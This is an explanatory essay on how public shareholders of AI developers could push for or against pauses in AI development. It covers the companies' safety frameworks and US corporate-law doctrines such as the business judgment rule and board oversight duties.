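# Public shareholders and a pause in AI development

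## What a pause is and how shareholders can press on one

A pause in AI development is a deliberate stop, for safety reasons, to some of the work of building or releasing AI models. Most of the debate about pauses is over whether one would be wise, and much less is about the people who own the developers. Six American companies build most of the best-known AI models outside China, and five of them now have shares that anyone with a brokerage account can buy. Those shareholders invested hoping for a return, and stopping work usually costs money, so one might expect them to resist. How much their resistance would matter depends on what stops and on whether an outside shareholder has any way to put pressure on the person who decides.

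### Four kinds of pause

The mildest kind of pause is a release delay, in which a company finishes training a model but holds it back from all or most customers. Two developers with public shareholders did this in the autumn of 2026. At the end of September, Google restricted access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, instead of releasing it to the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic followed two months later, eleven days after it became a listed company. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

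A company that delays a release loses the revenue the new model would have earned in the meantime. It can keep selling older models, and its researchers can keep using the new one, so it does not have to fall behind technically. But it can lose customers to a rival selling a better product, and a long delay starts to weaken its competitive position.

A deeper kind of pause is to halt training, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities. A company can break off a run partway or decline to start the next one. Revenue would hardly change at first, because customers pay for finished models. Profit might even rise for a quarter or two if the company used the idle chips to serve customers. The company would lose competitive position later, when its next model arrived late and rivals who had kept training already had theirs. Outsiders would also find a training halt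 much harder to spot than a missing product.

A program halt stops all research, training and new releases in a company's frontier AI program, and possibly the sale of existing models. The company loses revenue and competitive position, and how much this damages it depends on what else it sells. Alphabet has advertising and Microsoft has office software, so either could survive without a frontier AI program, though both have been building AI into those other products. For Anthropic or OpenAI, a program halt would come close to shutting the company down.

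In an industry-wide pause, developers stop together, either by agreement or because governments make them. Each gives up the revenue that new models would have brought, but none loses ground to the others as long as every significant developer takes part. A shareholder could therefore consistently oppose a training halt at one company and accept the same halt across all of them. Getting every significant developer to take part is difficult. Rivals do sign joint texts. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all signed the Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described in December 2026 as ten principles for steering "responsible development". A promise to stop would be a much greater commitment, because a company that kept it while a rival quietly carried on would lose its position and gain nothing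 in return.

### Shares, boards and the owners of the developers

A share is a small part of a company's ownership. Its holder gains when the price rises, receives part of any profit the company pays out, and normally has a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, often about a dozen people, but do not manage the business themselves. The board hires the chief executive, can dismiss that person, and approves the largest decisions. A company is listed when its shares trade on a stock exchange. It usually becomes listed through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. From then on, a US company must publish its accounts in a quarterly report after each of the first three quarters and in an annual report after the fourth. Investors compare the figures with what they expected and trade on the difference.

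A company receives money when it sells new shares, but not when investors later trade those shares among themselves. For example, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at an offer price of $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On their first day on the Nasdaq exchange, 19 November 2026, the shares opened at $111.50, touched $114.99 and dropped back to around $95 by mid-afternoon, but these price changes did not affect the amount Anthropic had raised.

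SpaceX had held the previous record for about five months. *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market* (Ruwitch, 2026) put its June offering at about $75 billion. SpaceX had acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, earlier in the year, so anyone who buys SpaceX shares also buys part of an AI developer.

| Developer | Owner in December 2026 | Listing status |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Listed |
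| Meta's AI groups | Meta | Listed |
| Microsoft's AI groups | Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI | Listed |
| xAI | SpaceX | Listed since June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Its own shareholders | Listed since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, staff and other private investors | Not listed; filed confidentially in June 2026, then put the listing off |

Alphabet and SpaceX are listed parents, meaning companies with publicly traded shares that own an AI developer. Meta and Microsoft are in much the same position, though their AI groups are part of the company itself. Investors can't buy or sell shares in Google DeepMind alone, so one who dislikes a release delay there has to weigh it against everything else Alphabet does, and may well conclude that the delay is too small to act on. Anthropic's business is its models, so its shareholders have no other large business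 to weigh a delay against.

Owning shares in a company also doesn't necessarily mean controlling it. Founders at several of these companies hold shares with extra votes, and at Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake elect most of the board.

### What the companies have promised about stopping

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities or failed tests require safeguards, a delay or a halt. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy. The current frameworks of Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind differ a good deal in how firmly they commit each company to stopping.

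Microsoft makes the plainest promise. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) states that if the company identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, "we will pause development and deployment" until its methods can address the risk. This covers both delaying a release and halting training. The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on release, but the framework doesn't name anyone who would order a halt to development. It also has no rule yet for loss of control, meaning a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. Microsoft is still researching how to test for that risk and how much of it to accept.

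Meta has softened its wording. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta wrote "we will stop development" of a model that reached critical risk and that it could not make safe. Meta announced version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The matching sentence in version 2 lacks those words, and development of a critical-risk model now proceeds "only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". A later passage is stricter and requires tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. As written, this is still a conditional training halt, but the default has changed from stopping to continuing under conditions. Meta also promises to protect a critical-risk model from theft only insofar as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allows cost to influence the decision even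 at the highest risk level.

Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release a model, and the board oversees compliance. Crossing a risk threshold does not necessarily delay a release. Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's "high risk" level before safeguards were applied, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The company released it in July after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

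Google DeepMind commits to delaying releases but hardly at all to halting training. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a dangerous capability level goes to outside users only after an "appropriate governance function", which the document does not identify, accepts the remaining risk. The *Frontier Safety Framework* requires safeguards against misuse before release and explicitly does not require them for further development. It does require security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for further development, but Google DeepMind can meet this requirement by matching the security that other companies apply to similar models.

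Competition also affects the release decision. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already public, Google DeepMind may count the added risk from releasing its own as low. A rival's release can therefore shorten a delay at Google before any shareholder has complained. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. Google is also moving the people who exercise that judgment, its 90-person AI responsibility team, out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which has raised fears for the team's independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

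Shareholders have no formal part in any of these decisions. Executives make them by judging what is "acceptable" or "sufficiently" safe, but executives answer to a board, which answers to whoever holds the votes. The companies can also rewrite the rules. The version history on Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists four versions in under two years. An investor who wanted fewer or more pauses could therefore press the company over a particular judgment or over the text of its rules.

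### The channels of pressure

Shareholders can sue, vote, buy a large stake to force a change, influence managers' pay, or sell. They can use any of these methods to push for or against a pause.

In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, for harming it. Shareholders can also sue over their own losses if the company misled them. Investors might complain that directors needlessly gave up profits by halting a program, or that they ignored warnings and failed to halt one before an accident.

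Shareholders vote mainly at the annual meeting, where they elect directors and can put forward proposals. Most proposals do not bind the board even if they pass. An investor who has more money and wants faster change can buy a stake of perhaps a few percent, campaign for a new strategy, and threaten to run rival candidates for the board. People in finance call this activism, whatever the investor's goal. The threat depends on winning votes, so it loses most of its force in a controlled company, where one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors.

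Executive pay is a less visible way to influence a pause. The board sets the chief executive's pay, and in the United States shareholders cast an advisory vote on it. Much of it is usually stock-based pay, meaning shares or options whose value depends on the share price or on set targets. When the chief executive decides whether to delay a release, a bonus for reaching a revenue target makes the delay personally expensive. A board could also reward an executive for meeting the safety framework.

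Lawsuits take years and annual meetings come once a year, so a six-week release delay would often end before either could affect it. Shareholders can sell in seconds, but selling takes no money out of the company. The shares pass to another investor, as they did all day on Anthropic's debut. If the buyer thinks the pause was sensible, the price may barely move. The price falls when investors in general think the company is worth less, and a lower price then puts pressure on managers in four indirect ways.

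The most personal is pay, since executives who hold shares and options become poorer along with everyone else.

Shareholders can also press on a company through its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors for their money. A company that wants to raise $10 billion must sell 100 million new shares at $100 each, but 125 million if the price has dropped to $80. The existing owners then keep a smaller fraction of the business for the same cash. This matters most to a developer that depends on outside money for its chips and data centers, and much less to one that can pay for them with profits from its other businesses.

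Companies also often buy other companies with their own shares instead of cash, and when their share price falls, they must give more shares for the same target. If a pause lowers a company's share price, the company may find it harder than a rival that has not paused to buy a smaller lab or a chip designer.

The last route is through staff. AI developers pay researchers partly in shares that they receive over several years, so a fall in the share price reduces the value of the shares they have yet to receive. The company can make up the difference with more shares or cash, at its shareholders' expense. If it does not, a researcher whose remaining shares have lost a third of their value has a reason to consider other offers, and rivals that did not pause are best placed to make them.

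## What directors of a listed company owe shareholders

American courts broadly accept shareholder primacy, the view that directors must run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Directors have to aim at the company's long-run value, but judges leave them a lot of freedom in deciding how. Many people believe the law is stricter and requires directors to make as much money as they can. If it did, a board that halted a profitable training run over a safety worry would be breaking the law. Many of the leading court decisions come from Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, as Meta was at the time of the lawsuit described below.

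### Henry Ford and craigslist

The most famous case is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919). In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company made a profit of about $60 million and had more than $52 million in cash. Henry Ford owned 58% of the shares, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 10%. According to the opinion, the company had paid $41 million in special dividends since 1911, but Henry Ford announced that it would pay no more of them. He wanted to employ more men and spread the benefits of the industrial system. He planned mines, ships and steelworks, and he cut the price of the car from $440 to $360 although the company could not make enough cars to meet demand. The Dodges accused him of telling them that shareholders had already got back more than they put in and deserved nothing more. They sued to force a dividend and stop the expansion.

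In *Dodge v. Ford*, the Michigan Supreme Court held that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". Directors may choose the means to that end, but they may not replace it with another. The court made the company pay a special dividend but let Ford build his new factory (Innov8social, 2011), leaving a huge investment decision to the board. A training halt is more like the factory than the dividend, since it is a decision about what to build and when. But a board would repeat Ford's mistake if it justified the halt by saying that shareholders had earned enough. Ford may not have meant this himself. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford: What Happened and Why?*, argues that he had a sound business reason, which was to secure his monopoly and share the proceeds with his workers, but that announcing it would have undermined the strategy.

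Delaware's best-known statement of the rule came from a dispute between eBay and the two men who controlled craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the company and ran it largely as a community service, with nearly all its classified ads free. eBay bought 28.4% of the shares in 2004 and launched a competing site in 2007, as its contract allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a "poison pill", a plan that restricted eBay from buying more shares and made its existing stake harder to sell. They also offered new shares to any shareholders who gave craigslist a right of first refusal on the shares they already held. Both men accepted, eBay declined, and eBay's stake fell to 24.9%.

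Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, cancelled both measures. The two men had argued that the pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler, who then headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, found that they had adopted it to punish eBay and had made no serious attempt to show that the culture made money for shareholders. He held that directors of a for-profit company cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that openly rejects maximizing shareholders' wealth.

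*eBay* is less of an obstacle to a pause than it may seem, because Chandler was applying a stricter test that Delaware courts use for takeover defenses. The test is stricter because directors who fight off a buyer may be protecting themselves. For ordinary business decisions, he wrote, the court does not question a rational judgment that charity, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders. Delaying a model is an ordinary business decision. Chandler also didn't order craigslist to start charging for its ads. *eBay* would matter more if directors disclaimed any interest in the company's value, or adopted a poison pill to keep out a buyer who wanted to end the pause.

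### Strine against Stout

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, takes the language of these cases at face value. In *Our Continuing Struggle with the Idea That For-Profit Corporations Seek Profit* (2012), he was perplexed that people are still dismayed when companies chasing profit harm their workers or the environment. In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), he wrote that directors must make stockholder welfare "their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. Vice Chancellor Laster quotes that passage in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). Strine does not much like the rule. In *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II*, he agrees with his critics about what the law should be, but thinks they misunderstand the current law and worries that their mistake will make it harder to change.

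The late Lynn Stout, a law professor, was the best-known of those critics. In Stout and Macey's *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (2008), she called *Dodge* bad law, at least as authority for maximizing shareholders' wealth, and wrote that no modern jurisdiction follows such a rule. She also considered its famous sentence unnecessary to the decision, which would mean it isn't binding. Jonathan Macey of Yale defended the decision in the same debate, as did *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (2022) later. Miller (2023) thinks the question was never really open, and cites American and English decisions going back to 1855.

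Strine has the stronger argument about current Delaware law. *eBay* and *McRitchie* were both decided after Stout's attack on *Dodge*, and both are hard to reconcile with it. But a board could justify a pause under either view. If Stout is right, the board has no duty to maximize profit. Under Strine's view, it has to serve the shareholders, but over the long run and by whatever lawful means it thinks best. It could reasonably conclude that releasing a dangerous model would cost more than delaying it, because of lawsuits, lost customers and harsh regulation. Laster writes that directors who make their company "a pariah" by harming the wider economy will not create lasting value for its shareholders.

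This justification only works if the company has a future in which to collect the benefit. In *Hutton v. West Cork Railway* (1883), one of Miller's English cases, the court held that a company may look after employees or customers for its own eventual good while it is in business, but not while it is closing down. A release delay or a training halt leaves the company in business. A permanent program halt at a company that only makes AI models might not, and its directors would need to argue that carrying on would destroy even more value. That argument is available to them, because the duty to seek long-run value is not a duty to keep going forever. Laster's example is a maker of buggy whips, whose directors would have acted loyally by selling to a competitor before the car caught on. (Anthropic's directors have more room than this, since it is a public benefit corporation and they must balance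 profit against a public purpose.)

### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder well known for his shareholder proposals, tried to use shareholder primacy to challenge the pursuit of profit at a single company. *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024) recounts how he sued Mark Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg and the rest of Meta's board with the backing of the nonprofit The Shareholder Commons.

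McRitchie started from the standard formula that directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders". He argued that sensible stockholders spread their money across many companies, so their returns depend on the whole market, which over time follows the whole economy. Directors who serve their stockholders must therefore, in his view, do what is best for the economy, even when it costs their own company money. He added that Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest, because so much of their wealth was in Meta shares, and that they should have to prove in court that their decisions were fair.

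The complaint relied heavily on press reports about leaked internal documents. According to these reports, Meta knew that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and Zuckerberg refused changes to Facebook's algorithm that would have reduced misinformation but also engagement. Meta's board had cited $5 billion of safety spending in its defense, while the company had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. McRitchie asked the court to start with companies large enough to affect the whole economy if it would not apply the new duty to every company. Meta's directors did not deny that they ran the company for its own value, but replied that Delaware law required them to do so.

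Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling depended on whom the directors served. Laster wrote that the claim could go ahead if they owed a duty to diversified investors, but he concluded that they owed it to Meta's shareholders only as shareholders of Meta.

No Delaware court had ever said this outright, so he inferred it from their decisions. Some of his best evidence came from mergers. When one listed company buys another at a high price, an investor who owns both pays the premium through one holding and receives it through the other. Such an investor should care only whether the combined business will do well. Yet Delaware judges have spent decades asking whether the seller's shareholders got enough. In *Revlon* (1986), directors preferred a bidder who promised to support the value of the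 company's notes. Many of the noteholders were probably still shareholders too, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been disloyal, because only people's interests as shareholders counted. Delaware courts also treat a director's large shareholding as a reason to trust the director, which makes no sense if the shareholding creates a conflict of interest.

These precedents bound Laster, and he didn't think the law should change. He took seriously the problem of externalities, the effects of a business on others that do not show up in its own costs, but he thought regulation should address it, not state corporate law. Companies can incorporate in any of the fifty states, and if Delaware tried to police the harm they do to the economy, those that objected would leave. He also pointed out that a company can adopt the duty McRitchie argued for by writing it into its charter,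 and he drafted sample clauses.

So shareholders cannot use this theory to force Meta to pause for the sake of the rest of their portfolios. It is less clear whether its directors may choose to do so. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) takes it as given that a board has some freedom to make that choice, but criticizes the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on it. According to Laster, directors can consider harm to the economy when it affects the company's own long-run value. That would not permit a board to halt training solely for the sake of other people, though a board facing a serious accident risk would rarely have trouble finding reasons that concern the company's own value.

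Directors' duties are much simpler when the law imposes the pause. Laster repeats Strine's remark that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers", and rejects the theory that a company may break the law if it is willing to pay the fine. If a government ordered an industry-wide pause, directors could not lawfully keep training models, even if the penalty would cost the company less than the delay.

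### What a diversified owner would want

The court rejected McRitchie's legal argument, but his economic argument is harder to dismiss. Investors whose holdings span nearly the whole market, sometimes called universal owners, own much of Meta. In June 2023 institutions held 75% of its publicly traded shares, and many of those institutions are legally required to diversify.

Suppose an AI developer halts a training run. The halt costs it $10 billion in lost business, but spares other companies $30 billion of damage from, say, cyberattacks that the new model would have made easier. An investor who owns a fraction *a* of the developer and a fraction *b* of each of the other companies gains 30*b* − 10*a* billion dollars. The investor therefore profits from the halt whenever *a* is less than three times *b*.

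| Investor | Share of the developer | Share of the other companies | Result of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 1% | 1% | Gains $200 million |
| Fund that favors the developer | 3% | 1% | Breaks even |
| Founder with no other investments | 13.6% | 0% | Loses $1.36 billion |

The founder's 13.6% is the share of Meta that Zuckerberg owned according to the complaint, and it came with majority control. The index fund would want the halt and the founder would not. Under *McRitchie*, the directors start from the $10 billion loss and may count the $30 billion in damage only to the extent that the company would bear it. If they expect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation to make the developer bear more than a third of the damage, the halt would save the company more than it loses, and they can order it for the company's sake. If they expect the developer to bear less, their duty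 to the company would weigh against a halt that would benefit diversified shareholders' portfolios.

But portfolio value is a poor measure of the public good. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who object that a company also hurts the rest of a portfolio when it competes hard. An index fund owns shares in several AI developers. If one paused and the others raised their prices, the fund might gain while customers paid more. Portfolio value also leaves out harm to people that doesn't reduce any company's profits.

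In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that companies should take into account that shareholders care about more than money. When a harm costs less to prevent than to undo, shareholders who care about it are better served if the company prevents it than if the company earns all it can and they give the money to good causes. For example, Walmart shareholders who worry about mass shootings would do better to stop the company selling high-capacity gun magazines than to spend their dividends on gun control. An AI catastrophe would be a more extreme case, since shareholders could not use their dividends to reverse it. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such choices, and some might accept a pause that lost them money.

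### The boardroom norm

A lawful pause can still seem improper to the directors who would have to order it. *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever* (Stout, 2013) describes a broad consensus in British and American business by the end of the twentieth century that managers should maximize "shareholder value", which in practice usually meant the share price. The law professor Lyman Johnson, quoted in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II*, considers Delaware law permissive and thinks profit maximization prevails through the norms of business and education. That education includes *Dodge*, which appears in most American textbooks on business associations. Rhee (2023) counted 1,145 citations of the case in legal scholarship. Macey considers maximizing shareholders' wealth an ethical requirement even where no court could practically enforce it.

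The norm can therefore prevent a pause that a court would have allowed. A director who wrongly believes that the law forbids a $10 billion halt will vote against it, and the question will never reach a judge who could correct the mistake. The norm also tends to give directors less time than the law does. They may legally wait years for a halt to pay off, but anyone who judges them by the share price will judge the decision the same day.

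Managers' views of whom a company should serve have changed while the law has stayed the same. In 1931 Adolf Berle argued that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd replied the next year that the public was coming to expect companies to perform a social service as well as make a profit. By 1954 Berle had conceded the argument, at least for the time being, because leading executives now spoke of their companies as citizens with duties to their communities. Laster stresses that only the managers' attitudes had changed. Directors in the 1950s owed shareholders the same legal duty as directors in the 1980s, when takeovers forced the courts to state it explicitly.

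## Whether shareholders could sue a board that halted an AI program

Suppose the largest model Alphabet has ever trained fails a safety test partway through its training run. The board halts the run, the shares fall 15%, and a shareholder sues the directors for giving up the company's lead. She would very probably lose, most likely before any director had to testify, but a few mistakes by the board could change that.

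Delaware law governs the duties of Alphabet's directors because the company is incorporated there, as the cover of its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to March shows.

### Asking the board to sue itself

Every Alphabet shareholder has lost the same 15%, because investors now expect the company to earn less. Delaware law treats an injury of this kind as the company's own. The shareholder therefore has to bring a derivative suit, and any damages would go to Alphabet. (A suit over misleading statements to investors would be a separate claim.)

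Since the claim belongs to Alphabet, the board normally decides whether to pursue it. Before suing, the shareholder must either ask the board to sue (a "demand") or show that a demand would be futile. Here she would be asking the directors to sue themselves. If they refused, a court would usually respect the refusal, so plaintiffs often skip the demand and argue futility. They must support that argument with specific facts in the complaint, before they can question witnesses.

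The current test comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). In 2016 the board of Facebook, as Meta was then called, approved a plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his shares and keep control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. It had spent more than $20 million on its defense and paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then sued to recover that money for the company, without making a demand. The court threw the case out and told judges to ask three questions about each director:

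- Did the director get a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who got such a benefit or faces such liability?

The plaintiff can skip the demand if the answer to any of these questions is yes for at least half the board. Facebook had nine directors and did not dispute that three could not judge the claim impartially, so the fund had to show the same of two more. It failed to do so, even though it alleged that Peter Thiel was Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor and that Netflix, which Reed Hastings co-founded, bought advertising from Facebook.

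Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten directors, so the shareholder would need five. She might start with the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, none of whom Alphabet counts as independent, but a halt brings them no obvious benefit. Page's 389 million shares with ten votes each would also have lost 15% of their value. If no director benefited, no other director can be too close to one who did. She would then have to argue that at least five directors are likely to be liable.

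A shareholder who sued would have a stronger case if a director owned a large stake in a rival developer that stood to gain from the halt. She would still have to show that at least four other directors were beholden to that person. This would be easiest if the conflicted director were Page or Brin, who together hold 52.7% of the votes. But Zuckerberg also controlled Facebook, and Thiel still counted as independent despite their friendship.

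### The business judgment rule

Whether the directors are likely to be liable depends mostly on the business judgment rule, the courts' presumption that directors decided properly if they were informed, unconflicted and acting in good faith. Ross Aronstam & Moritz's *Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* explains that the rule focuses judges on how the board reached its decision rather than on the decision itself. If the process was sound and the decision was rational, a judge would have to let the halt stand even if the judge thought it was a serious mistake.

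The classic example is *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968). By 1966 every major league baseball team except the Chicago Cubs had lights in its park and played most of its home games at night. The Cubs had lost money on baseball in each of the previous five years. William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer with two shares according to the Illinois Courts, sued to make the directors install lights and pay damages. He alleged that Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the company, thought baseball was a "daytime sport", worried about the neighborhood, and had admitted he did not care whether night games would make money.

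The Illinois appeals court dismissed the case. In the opinion, which the Caselaw Access Project has published, the judges supplied business reasons that Wrigley had not given. A declining neighborhood might keep fans away and reduce the value of the ballpark. The judges held that the decision was the directors' to make, without saying that Wrigley was right. They also rejected the argument that the Cubs were negligent because every other team had lights, since directors have no duty to "follow the crowd".

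Alphabet's shareholder would make much the same argument, with rival developers in place of rival teams. Her evidence would be better in one respect, because she could cite the 15% fall as investors' estimate of the damage, while Shlensky never alleged that night games would bring a net gain after costs. But the estimate concerns only whether the halt was expensive, and the rule lets directors make expensive decisions. A chapter on the case, *Why Didn't the Cubs Have to Play Night Baseball?*, says the rule is why very few courts have ever held directors liable for failing to maximize shareholder value.

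### How a board could lose the presumption

Directors who are badly informed can lose the protection of the business judgment rule. *Due Care as a Prerequisite for Protection Under the Business Judgment Rule* summarizes the standard example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Jerome Van Gorkom, the head of Trans Union, surprised its board by announcing that he had found a buyer for the company. The directors approved the sale after a two-hour meeting, relying entirely on what he told them. The Delaware Supreme Court held them personally liable for gross negligence.

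Alphabet's board might do something similar if it stopped a run costing billions of dollars after a short call with Pichai. A failed test could easily be urgent enough to make this tempting. Unlike the sale of a company, however, a training halt is not final, because engineers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the last one. The board could stop the run for a week on limited information, hear from the people who ran the test, and only then decide on a longer halt.

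Even a careless board would probably not have to pay. Delaware allows a company to put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from damages for carelessness, including gross negligence. Facebook's charter has such a clause, as do those of most large Delaware companies, so this section assumes that Alphabet's does too. The clause would also help the directors argue that shareholders must ask the board to bring the claim before suing themselves. In *United Food*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can judge a claim impartially when the charter protects them from liability for it. A complaint that accused Alphabet's board only of rushing would therefore fail at this first step.

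The clause covers only money damages, so the shareholder could still ask a judge to order Alphabet to restart the run, just as Shlensky asked a court to order lights. She would face the same demand requirement and presumption. A judge would also be reluctant to manage a training run, and there might be nothing to restart by the time of a ruling. The fund in *United Food*, for example, sued in 2018 and did not lose its appeal until September 2021.

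If Alphabet's board halted training, a shareholder could also claim waste, because the company had already paid for the computing behind an unfinished model. Waste means a deal so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company got enough in return. After two crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing let its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, retire with unvested shares worth about $38.6 million. Shareholders called this waste, but the Delaware Court of Chancery judge in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) thought the board could have been exercising valid business judgment. Alphabet's board would have an easier case because the company would have reduced its risk of an accident and would still own the partly trained model.

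### The reasons in the minutes

The charter clause does not cover bad faith, so a badly worded explanation of the halt could seriously weaken the directors' defense. Delaware courts find bad faith when directors deliberately pursue a purpose other than the company's interests. Suppose Alphabet's minutes recorded that the board stopped the run for the benefit of humanity, whatever the effect on Alphabet. The shareholder could then argue that the directors were disloyal rather than careless, and that the charter therefore did not protect them. Because all ten had voted for the halt, she could also argue that all ten faced liability and that a demand was futile.

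A shareholder who sued might still lose, even if the directors had said they were putting humanity ahead of shareholders. Wrigley allegedly said something similar, and an Illinois court found business reasons for his decision. But the Delaware court in the later *eBay* case was much less tolerant of directors who openly put another purpose ahead of shareholders. A board that is sincerely worried about humanity can avoid this problem by recording how an accident would also hurt Alphabet. Boeing, for example, estimated in 2020 that the 737 MAX disaster had cost it $20 billion, plus more than $2.5 billion in litigation costs, and regulators grounded the planes for twenty months.

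The board should record in its minutes what the test measured, how badly the model failed, and how much the staff trusted the result. It should note what Google DeepMind's safety framework required, since following a policy adopted before the problem arose is good evidence of a rational process. It should also compare the halt with alternatives, such as continuing under tighter security, and give rough estimates of what stopping and an accident would each cost Alphabet. Finally, it should name any director with a stake in a rival and state what would have to happen before training resumed.

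Shareholders can ask to inspect a company's records before they sue, and missing records can weaken the directors' defense. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights the judge's remark that a court may reasonably infer that helpful information does not exist if it is missing from the documents a company hands over.

### Suing a board that did not halt

A different shareholder might sue if Alphabet's board ignored the failed test and an accident followed. This would be a *Caremark* claim, named after a 1996 Delaware case about directors' duty to monitor their company. The plaintiff can argue either that the board never tried to set up a system for reporting important risks to it, or that it had such a system and consciously ignored the warnings. In both cases the directors must have known that they were failing in their duty, so the claim is one of disloyalty,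 which a charter clause cannot excuse.

For a long time these claims almost never succeeded, but two product-safety cases made them look more serious. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) recounts how a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three customers in early 2015. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off over a third of its workers. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject. Managers had received worrying reports, but the minutes did not show that the board ever heard about them. The court reinstated the shareholder's claims, which a lower court had dismissed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the board had to make a reasonable effort to monitor "mission critical" issues, and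 food safety is among the most critical for an ice cream company.

Boeing's directors faced a similar complaint. According to the shareholders' allegations, which the judge had to accept at that stage, no board committee was responsible for airplane safety. Boeing's analysis had found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the plane's new flight-control software, but managers did not tell the board. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors held an optional call. In February 2019 they formally decided to delay any investigation. They did not discuss grounding the plane until after a second crash, when the US aviation regulator had already grounded the fleet.

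The Delaware Court of Chancery let both versions of the oversight claim against Boeing's directors proceed. It had one director's own words as evidence that they knew better. Shortly after the second crash, Arthur Collins suggested devoting a whole board meeting to quality, and recalled that at Medtronic, where he had also been a director, every board meeting began with safety, before any discussion of the stock price. The case ended in a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

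### How far the oversight duty reaches AI

Alphabet would struggle to deny that AI is central to its business. It told shareholders in 2026 that AI was "fundamental" to its core operations, in a statement quoted by SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that helps investors press companies on social issues. SHARE was campaigning for a proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee. It complained that none of Alphabet's committee charters assigned responsibility for AI, whereas Microsoft and Meta each had a committee responsible for it. It also cited a finding by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, that 63% of the hundred largest US listed companies had given AI oversight to a specific committee.

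Alphabet's position looks uncomfortably like that of Boeing, whose audit committee charter covered "risk" but did not mention safety. But the judge in the Boeing case said that the lack of a committee was not decisive and that directors could design their own system. Alphabet responds that its full board oversees AI risk, with help from several committees. That should be enough if the board regularly hears about failed tests and discusses them, but adding safety to a charter would not help the board much if it relies on managers to raise the subject when they see fit.

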